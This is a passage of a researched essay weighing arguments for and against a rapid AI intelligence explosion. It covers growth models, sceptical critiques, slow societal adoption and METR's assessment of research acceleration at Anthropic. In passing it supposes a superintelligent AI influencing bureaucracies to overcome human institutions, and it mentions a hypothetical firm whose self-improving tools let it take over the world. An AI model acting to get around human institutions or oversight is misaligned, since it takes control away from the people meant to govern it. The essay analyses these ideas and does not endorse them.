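Physical inputs can grow too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster research to lead to an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. Machines already do much of the work in manufacturing, but they need people to run them, so a country that doubles its machines without doubling its workers gets much less than twice the output. If AI and robots could replace nearly all human labour, the workforce would grow along with the machines, and doubling both would roughly double output.

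The doubling time depends on how long everything in the chain takes to build and how much of the output goes back into building more. New power plants and high-technology factories take about one to three years to build, though Tesla's factory in Shanghai took ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that automated factories can copy themselves in two years and that three-quarters of them are always doing so. The stock then grows by a factor of 1.75 every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

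Their second estimate comes from the price of a robot. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and, by working almost around the clock, does the work of about five employees who each earn $50,000 a year. That work is worth about $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity, repairs and wear, the robot would pay for itself in just over five months. If all the earnings went into buying more robots, their number could double about twice a year. This estimate is less reliable because it values the robot's work at today's wages. As robots spread, the price of their work would fall and the payback time would lengthen. But robots would also get cheaper. If their cost fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, as the cost of solar panels has, a 100,000-fold increase in production would cut it by about 97.5%.

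In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Benjamin Todd cites a growth model from Epoch AI that gives a similar result to the factory estimate. In the model, if general-purpose robots cost less than $10,000, output grows 30% a year and so doubles in about 2.6 years. Todd also thinks the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could be converted to make between 100 million and a billion robots a year.

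In theory, industry could double much faster, since fruit flies can double their mass in under a week, but industry also needs chip factories and planning permission. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a slow start, because people would have to help build the first capable robots. At a doubling time of two and a half years, industry would grow 16-fold in a decade. That growth would relieve the shortage of laboratories and equipment only gradually, since AI research effort would have grown millions of times over.

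### Revenue that buys chips

Economic growth can also speed up AI progress without a software-only explosion. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues note that this loop already operates within individual AI companies, and that it could speed up AI progress before it has a large effect on the wider economy.

Todd cites estimates that leading AI companies increase their computing power three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. Historically, each doubling of investment in chips has bought about five times as much computing power. If both patterns continued, each round of reinvestment would return more than went in. But chips may not have caused all of the revenue growth, because algorithms were improving in the same years. Investors also paid for many of the chips, and they will keep doing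 so only while they expect a return.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when such loops lead to acceleration. In words, growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In symbols, the condition is

ρ(M) > 1

M is a grid of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage by which additions to one stock, such as algorithms, training chips or data, speed up when another stock is 1% larger. ρ(M) is the grid's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for how strongly all the links together amplify growth. For an AI company that reinvests its revenue, Cunningham and colleagues show that the condition becomes

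qs/(1−p) + yt + qye/(1−p) > 1

The first term is the software loop. The second is revenue spent on training compute and data, and the third is revenue spent on chips for research. The letters stand for these elasticities, shown with invented values:

| Letter | Effect of 1% more… | …on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Algorithmic efficiency | The rate of new improvements, directly | 0.4 |
| q | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability | 2 |
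| s | AI capability | The rate of new improvements | 0.2 |
| y | AI capability | Revenue | 0.5 |
| t | Training compute and data | AI capability | 0.5 |
| e | Chips for research | The rate of new improvements | 0.1 |

The first three values come from the earlier example, in which progress faded on a fixed stock of chips. The software loop contributes 0.67, which is too little for acceleration on its own. The two economic terms add 0.25 and 0.17, raising the total to about 1.08, which is enough. If better AI earned no extra revenue, y and both economic terms would be zero. That could happen if AI improved only at narrow tasks such as tuning its own algorithms.

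In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning that growth in the model heads to infinity. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. That condition is demanding because the tasks that people find hardest to automate are the ones that create bottlenecks.

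Todd expects the loops through chips, robots and general innovation to take five to twenty years, compared with months for a software explosion. An example of this slower growth is GATE, an Epoch AI model that starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks. With its default settings, world output doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after fifteen, mainly because of investment in chips and automation. At 3% a year, that much growth would take about 115 years.

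### From discovery to use

The weakest step in the argument is the one from more research to technology that people use. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate this step from past productivity growth, which already reflects how long people took to adopt new technology. But those figures come from a period when adoption only had to keep up with research at its ordinary pace, so they cannot show whether hospitals, builders and regulators could absorb ideas ten times as fast. O'Reilly's *AI and the Next Economy* warns that if AI speeds up discovery but not diffusion, the result will be "headlines and paper wealth", and broad growth will take much longer.

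MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a fixed delay would only postpone the century of progress by a few years. This is true of some delays. Suppose every new drug needs eight years of trials. If ten times as many candidates enter trials each year, ten times as many drugs come out eight years later. But this requires ten times as many patients, doctors and trial sites, and without them the candidates would have to wait. Delays also add up when each discovery depends on the one before. Five such drugs, each based on the trial results of the last, would take 40 years however quickly AI designed them.

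Some delays come from rules that people could change. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice. They expect the rewards for moving faster to put pressure on such rules. If even a few countries allowed rapid industrial growth, they would soon hold most of the world's industry. Todd adds that AI workers could step into existing jobs, so firms wouldn't have to reorganise as they did for earlier technologies. These arguments are stronger for factories and office work than for medicine, where patients still have to take a drug long enough to show whether it is safe. Amodei is less confident about economic growth in poor countries than about new medicines, because human constraints matter more for growth.

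Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* goes further. Its author usually argues that people overestimate AI's near-term effects, and agrees that regulation, politics and other bottlenecks will slow AI down, but only "for a while". In one imagined example, a company or government lands ten thousand robots on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where they need no permits and put nobody out of work. The robots double in number every year for a decade and then every six months, reaching ten trillion by 2075. The example shows how machines that can copy themselves might eventually get around human institutions. But this growth takes 20 years, and people and AI would first have to make three decades of advances on Earth.

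## The case that self-improvement will keep losing force

Many people who build or study AI accept that it already helps to create better AI, but doubt that this feedback will keep accelerating progress. They expect improvements to get harder to find, or the remaining work to get harder to automate, faster than better AI can compensate. Most still expect rapid progress as long as companies keep adding chips and money.

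### Many small pieces

Robin Hanson made an early version of this case in 2008, in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson thought a mind is powerful because it holds a huge stock of knowledge and specialised skills, which people add to one small piece at a time. He didn't think any single insight into the design of minds would replace that stock. He also expected many firms to develop the pieces and to buy, copy or license one another's work, so no project could get far ahead of the rest.

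To show how odd the alternative is, Hanson imagined an investor receiving a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found tools that are good for improving one another, and it plans to keep the best versions to itself and keep improving them until it can take over the world. A sensible investor would refuse, because tools have always helped improve other tools, and the resulting bursts of progress usually fade quickly. By Hanson's count, at most three such bursts in human history were large enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

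Yudkowsky replied that the earlier tools all depended on human brains, which stayed the same as the tools improved, whereas an AI that redesigns itself also improves the designer. He added that a few changes in design may matter more than a large stock of knowledge, since human and chimpanzee brains differ little by the standards of evolution, yet their abilities differ enormously.

Later evidence partly supports each of them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also worked for images and much else, which favours Yudkowsky. Patel and a student also compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training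 than better designs. This is closer to Hanson's picture of accumulated content.

Hanson's expectation about firms has held up less well. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay AI researcher Nathan Lambert published on Interconnects in March 2026, describes two or perhaps three companies pulling away from the others. In any case, the number of firms mostly affects who gets ahead. If ten companies copied one another's improvements, the whole field could still accelerate.

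### Loops that return less than they cost

In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the software engineer Steve Newman (2023) also imagined a manufacturer that spends its profits on research. The research lowers its costs and raises its profits, which pay for more research, until the company makes everything on Earth and starts colonies on other planets. Real companies invest in research every year without growing like this, because a dollar of research often brings back less than a dollar. Newman gives the example of a firm that spends $5 million on a process that makes its $10 million annual production 3% cheaper. The firm saves $300,000 a year and needs more than 16 years to recover the money.

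The same thing can happen in AI. Newman estimated that full automation might be like having a hundred times as many researchers. As in Aschenbrenner's forecast, progress would speed up far less than that, because they would all share the same chips for experiments. Newman also expected three further obstacles at about the point where AI matches the best researchers:

- Text written by people would no longer be enough to train on, since it cannot take a model far beyond human ability.
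- The easy improvements would be gone.
- Intelligence might run into some basic limit of complexity, much as gravity limits what rockets can lift.

On balance, Newman thought progress might double in speed for several years, or AI might only keep the existing pace going a little longer. Newman did not rule out either outcome for AI that is clearly better than the best researchers.

The first obstacle now looks smaller than it did in 2023. Developers have learned to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, so nobody has to write out the solutions. In autumn 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes Patel on how recently models had struggled to add four-digit numbers. The other two obstacles remain possible.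 The story about the manufacturer doesn't show how large they are, because companies also stop growing when their markets fill up or governments break them up, and neither applies to a program that improves its own algorithms.

The philosopher David Thorstad has developed the objection in more detail, against the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement until it causes a break in human history. Thorstad argues that this claim needs strong evidence because it requires fast growth to continue for a long time, and several things usually end fast growth. Good ideas become harder to find, as they have in chip design. A process with many steps can move only as fast as its slowest essential step. Hardware eventually meets physical limits. Large increases in computing power have also often produced only modest gains in what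 computers can do, for example in chess and weather forecasting.

Thorstad also examines the evidence for Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which ties design ability to intelligence. Chalmers pointed out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped invent the computer. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from an early stage, when large discoveries were still within reach, and that the thesis has to hold over many steps.

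These are good reasons to doubt an explosion, but they do not show that self-improvement will keep losing force. The growth models already include the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, but they also include an AI research staff that grows with each improvement, which chip design never had.

A short calculation from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy illustrates how slowly intelligence could grow through self-improvement. It assumes that designing machines is like playing chess, where each addition of computing power helps less than the last, and that intelligence therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time T is then roughly proportional to T × log T. Between T = 100 and T = 1,000, it grows 15-fold, compared with tenfold if growth were linear.

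Chess also shows that the apparent size of a gain depends on the scale used to measure it. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten. If each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points, the gains look small on the rating scale, but each one multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. Neither scale measures how much better a machine has become at designing machines.

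### Naam's estimate

The same difficulty affects the most specific sceptical estimate. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) calculates from the best current data that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If a loop that weak had a total between 0.1 and 0.2 in the earlier test for self-sustaining acceleration, where 1 is the threshold, algorithms would keep improving indefinitely on a fixed stock of chips and people, but almost in a straight line. Over ten times as long, they would improve only about 13 to 18 times as much.

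Smith, who published the essay on his blog, reduces Naam's case to four points:

1. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
2. Each gain in AI capability speeds up research by less than the one before.
3. Faster progress therefore needs exponentially more chips and money.
4. There is no sign yet that AI progress is accelerating.

Naam's fourth point is weaker now than when his essay appeared on 27 September 2026. In early November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith also summarises, agree that progress has accelerated. They also find that each unit of progress has become more expensive, which supports Naam's third point. Progress can speed up while becoming more expensive if spending has grown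 fast enough to cover the higher cost.

Whether returns are diminishing, however, depends on how capability is measured. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold. Plotted against compute, the score flattens out, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. But a point on the index has no fixed value. If 6.5 points double the length of the tasks a model can complete, 1% more compute brings 0.7% longer tasks, and returns still diminish. If 6.5 points quadruple that length, 1% more compute brings 1.4% longer tasks, and the same data show increasing returns.

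The capability scale would not matter if researchers could measure the whole loop. The test multiplies the gain in capability from better algorithms by the gain in research speed from more capability. A scale that doubles the first number halves the second, so the product stays the same. A graph of capability against compute or money covers only part of the loop. To determine how strong the loop is, researchers also need to measure how much faster research goes when the AI gets better.

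The data also come from years in which people did much of the research, so they are only indirect evidence about a loop in which AI does all of it. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. He expects AI to progress extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

Even if Naam is right about algorithms, other feedback loops could sustain self-improvement. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that AI could improve chip design and expand chip production. These loops would start more slowly than one in software but could still become very fast. They estimate that effective compute could increase by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits.

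### Where people stay in the loop

Lambert's objection comes from his experience training models. In his view, a runaway loop requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each generation brings larger gains than the last, and that nothing is lost along the way. He accepts that AI has become central to AI development, but thinks friction prevents all three conditions from being met. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement" and expects that, in hindsight, progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

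Part of the friction comes from the kind of research AI can automate. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) can already run experiments that lower a model's error on a test, but a lower error doesn't always make the model more useful. The best researchers have to improve many things at once without making others worse. Lambert says more than 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training a leading model lies in the final 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that automated machine learning caused excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job.

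The other losses come from scale and from company politics. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that many agents working in parallel would bring dramatic gains. As for politics, Lambert doubts that companies will let AI decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of chips. This last obstacle is the easiest to remove, since a company under pressure from rivals could choose to give AI more control.

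In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. A company, with its staff, chips and models, is certainly improving itself, but people remain part of the process and can slow it down. Even when a computer checks a model's answers during training, somebody has to decide which problems are worth solving and what counts as a good answer. A model improving itself without people would also have to supply the goals and the checks. Salvaggio compares such a closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. Many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, and without new input the signal turns to noise.

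Salvaggio cites an experiment that tested this more directly. Researchers gave AI agents the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents designed and ran the experiments and drew conclusions, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the research, making poor use of feedback and continuing with approaches that had clearly failed. This is better evidence than a programming benchmark, because choosing a question and knowing when to give up are the parts of research that are hardest to check automatically. But the experiment tested only one generation of models, so it is weak evidence of how soon a later one might do better.

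Patel argues that AI research has many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and how many open mathematical problems it solves. A model that improved only at AI research could use such measures to build a more general successor. Cindy Wu objected that inventing a measure nobody can game is most of the work. Patel answers that breakthroughs usually show up on many measures at once, and that most improvements in data have come from AI researchers with no special knowledge of other fields. Patel's argument weakens Lambert's claim that the research AI can automate is too narrow. It is a weaker reply to Salvaggio, because people chose the measures in Patel's examples.

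### Why the same data do not settle it

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought people with both views together for a day and a half. The participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and Newman was one of the organisers. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report that they often talked past one another because they had different models of research in mind:

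| Model | What happens as AI takes over research tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI soon overcomes each bottleneck, and the gains build on one another | AI becomes far more capable than people |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more, but the research yields too little to keep the gains growing | Capabilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest | Progress stays manageable, with people closely involved |
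| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

The first three could look much the same for years, because in all of them AI takes over a growing share of the work at first. They differ mainly in what happens later.

Each side can therefore explain away evidence that seems to count against it. At the time of the workshop, leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the model to the computer, and predict a sudden improvement once developers fixed it. Similarly, people who expect an explosion can see its start in a rising share of automated tasks, while sceptics can reply that AI is doing the tasks that are easiest to describe and grade, and so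 will reach the hard ones sooner. Seeing no bottleneck so far also proves little, because one may exist that has not started to matter yet.

The most informative benchmarks would test whether AI can come up with research ideas or lead a research programme, but Toner and colleagues knew of none. AI will probably take over these parts of AI research last, so clear evidence on them might arrive only shortly before full automation. Despite their differences, the participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one now.

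The forecasts have also moved closer together than the arguments suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil argues the sceptical side against Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel summarises Erdil's position as about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In the discussion, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance over the next three years of a software loop strong enough to fit about ten years of progress into six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak for a higher figure, because the loop would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before it faded.

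Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research in 2027 is slightly more likely than not. According to Patel, the two still agree that the gap between their probabilities is not huge and that the world needs a serious plan either way. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

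## The case that society absorbs new technology slowly

Even if AI research speeds up enormously, society may not change at the same pace. Researchers invent methods, but other people have to turn them into products, adopt those products, and rearrange their work around them. If those later steps take decades, faster research shortens the whole process only a little. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) give the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over several decades. They say the argument would hold no matter how much progress in AI methods sped up.

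### From method to reorganised work

Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the path from the laboratory to society into four stages. Different things limit the speed of each:

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Making a system reliable enough for real use |
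| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning what the tool is good for and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Changing organisations and laws, which often takes collective action |

In some fields, new methods now become working products very quickly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, started with little more than the rules of chess and surpassed every human player after a few hours of practice against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect more useful data. But the process took more than two decades, because safety concerns limited how far developers could expand testing in each round.

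If adoption and adaptation take most of the time, speeding up only the earlier stages shortens the whole process modestly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology spends 2 years in invention, 4 in product development, 4 in early adoption and 20 in adaptation, for a total of 30. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the total falls to 28.2 years. If it also makes product development ten times faster, the total falls to 24.6. To fit everything into 3 years, adoption and adaptation would have to go ten times faster too. Real stages overlap, which shortens the total, but the last two would still take up most of it.

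MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a fixed delay only postpones progress, which is true if society can absorb many technologies at once. But a hospital that needs five years to reorganise around one new system may not be able to reorganise around ten in the same five years.

### What the position now concedes

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to take over AI research gradually. They thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, which they also expected to matter less than others did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

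Later that year they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year economic growth, while the AI Futures Project members expect AI to transform the world radically within a decade.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, concede more about the technology than the 2025 essay did. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously enough to plan regular tests for it, though they say AI agents so far can't do open-ended research. They also call AI transformative, which is consistent with the 2025 essay's comparison of AI to electricity. Their central claim is still that the speed of human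 and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will.

The title refers to a chart that sorts people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its use seriously. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people do both. They say many heads of AI companies often ignore the obstacles, and cite the prediction of a compressed century as an example. That criticism is unfair to Amodei, whose version of the prediction starts from a list of these obstacles.

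Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. They note that clinical trials take years but, unlike many sceptics, also ask whether computer simulations or different regulation could make testing faster. This makes their forecast of slow change less firm. If people can reform the institutions that cause the delays, slow change is partly a choice, and successful reforms would bring some of the speed that Kapoor and colleagues doubt.

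### Where the delays come from

Safety rules slow adoption most where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their future, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, partly because it is hard to test a complex model for every situation it might meet. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulators try to catch such failures before a product reaches patients, which takes time.

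The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the most detailed reply to the essay, objects that these examples come from the most cautious users, while the least cautious will set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask ChatGPT about a patient today. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a survey in which only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, and adds that much medical use of AI is routine, such as transcribing notes. Either way, a doctor still decides on the treatment, so such use can spread quickly without changing medicine much.

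The evidence from other high-risk fields has become less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that organisations are adopting it faster than they can guard against the risks.

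Liability can slow adoption even when a technology needs no prior approval. A doctor who follows a chatbot's bad advice may face a malpractice claim, so doctors have good reason to check the advice first. But the threat works only when people can trace harm to its cause, which is usually possible after a car crash but much harder with a social media feed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that neither markets nor regulators have done enough to make social media companies careful. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars in this respect and others social media.

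Another delay comes from knowledge that exists only inside organisations. Staff may know which supplier is always late or which rule everyone ignores but never write it down, so an AI can't learn it by reading. Developers may need a separate round of trial and correction in every industry and, for complex tasks, in every organisation. Privacy rules and reluctance to share sensitive data make it harder to learn from many organisations at once.

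Better AI could shorten this delay by learning from fewer examples. The AI Futures Project argues that since teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the decades that self-driving cars needed probably reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns. This is a good argument about learning, but it is weaker on safety because fatal crashes are rare. However quickly its cars learn, a company needs a great deal of driving to show that they cause fewer fatal crashes.

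Adoption is slower when work is hard to check, because AI improves at it more slowly and buyers can't easily tell when the AI has become good enough. Sorting legal requests by area of law has a right answer, but preparing a legal filing doesn't, because good lawyers disagree about strategy. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor think automating work like legal filings would change the profession most. In their view, the only sure test of a product is to build it and try it with professionals in realistic conditions, which takes much longer than running a benchmark.

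Finally, people need time to change how they work, even when a product reaches them instantly. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor use this figure to show that a tool can be available without being widely used. But use of the reasoning models rose sharply when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically, so a product change removed what had looked like a barrier of human habit.

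Organisations often adopt new technology slowly, and they are hard to bypass. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, and air traffic control still depended on mid-twentieth-century technology in 2025 despite its obvious drawbacks. AI may also speed up steps that were not causing the delay. For example, a judge won't reach a decision any sooner if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many documents.

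### Could AI shorten the later stages too?

Critics reply that AI could spread much faster than earlier technologies. The American Enterprise Institute's *the coming acceleration* suggests that recursive AI could shorten diffusion from decades to years. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The point is fair, since slow adoption of AI that can do parts of a job is weak evidence about how quickly AI that can do the whole job would be adopted.

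An AI that can do a whole job needs less reorganisation around it, as Todd also argued. The AI Futures Project adds that AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that fitting it into existing work is almost trivial. A lawyer, for example, can consult it like a paralegal. This reply directly addresses the argument because adaptation is usually the longest stage. An AI worker that had learned a firm's unwritten rules could also pass them on to every other copy in the firm.

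Most jobs, however, include more than their main task. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's account of truck drivers, who also inspect and repair their trucks, secure the freight, deal with customers and do paperwork. An AI that could only drive on highways would leave those other tasks to someone else. The reply therefore becomes strong only once AI can handle open-ended work and, in many jobs, physical work. Even then, an AI that could do everything a surgeon does would need permission to operate on patients.

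New firms could also replace slow ones. A company that builds its work around AI from the start has no old routines to change. This answers the case for slow adoption in markets that are easy to enter, such as software. The answer is weaker where the law protects existing firms, as with the bans on AI-enabled legal advice that Kapoor and colleagues mention, and weaker still for courts and power grids, which a start-up can't replace. Aggressive newcomers also don't always win. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

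Some effects of AI require very little adoption. The AI Futures Project's scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and the military. One conversation with a chatbot could shape a government policy. The reply cites press reports in April 2025 that AI may have produced the formula behind new American tariffs, which the government denied. A few people could also use AI to design a weapon or attack a computer network before most firms have decided whether to buy it.

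This reply doesn't address the claim that the economy will change slowly. A cyberattack can do great damage in a day, but it doesn't bring decades of new medicine or industry. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it needs a separate, deeper study. But the reply does make slow diffusion less reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to misuse is to strengthen defences such as email filters and to use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. Those defences also have to spread, and while an attacker needs only one working tool, defenders may have to persuade thousands of organisations to install a fix. If organisations adapt slowly, attackers have longer to exploit them.

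Narayanan and Kapoor's argument already allows for very fast AI research, so rapid adoption inside AI companies doesn't count against it. The AI Futures Project suggests that fast research could speed up change in the rest of society because a superintelligent AI could influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. That would answer the argument, but it assumes that a sufficiently capable AI can overcome human institutions, which is what the two sides disagree about.

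Competition between states might shorten some of the legal delays. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor saw no sign that governments were rushing to adopt AI carelessly, and they didn't expect a race, because a country suffers most of the accidents its own unsafe systems cause. They compared AI to nuclear power, which, unlike nuclear weapons, caused no arms race. *ai is not normal technology* argues that Western countries must not slow their defences while their adversaries build up offensive capabilities. That argument is mainly about security, so it is little help in predicting how fast hospitals or builders will adopt AI.

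Competition between countries matters more to this argument if a country can gain a lasting economic lead by loosening its rules, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect for industrial growth. A government that fears falling behind can change the law to shorten a permit process, but it has much less control over how quickly people in thousands of firms learn to work differently.

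## How much AI is speeding up AI research

For most of 2026, evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research came mainly from AI companies counting their own output, such as lines of code. Those counts are hard to convert into a speed of research. In November, METR published a measurement it had made inside Anthropic. It is the best public evidence so far that AI research has sped up, although most of the data behind it remain secret.

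### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change came from AI. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with employees and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish all the relevant information itself because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

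Because METR worked from inside, it could include models that the public has never seen. These models matter because a model can help with research before it is released, or even if it never is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would fit a simpler explanation, that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and progress then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make a lasting change of pace more plausible.

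Most of the METR team, though not all of it, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 |
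| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made roughly two years of progress in one. This estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of the test problems is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, which may exaggerate the later increase.

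METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case the true acceleration is smaller than it looks. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading.

A faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain it, but thinks other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and traced it to reasoning models. An invention like that can speed up progress even if people did all the research behind it.

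For October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

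Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to verify. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders have to take this important finding on trust.

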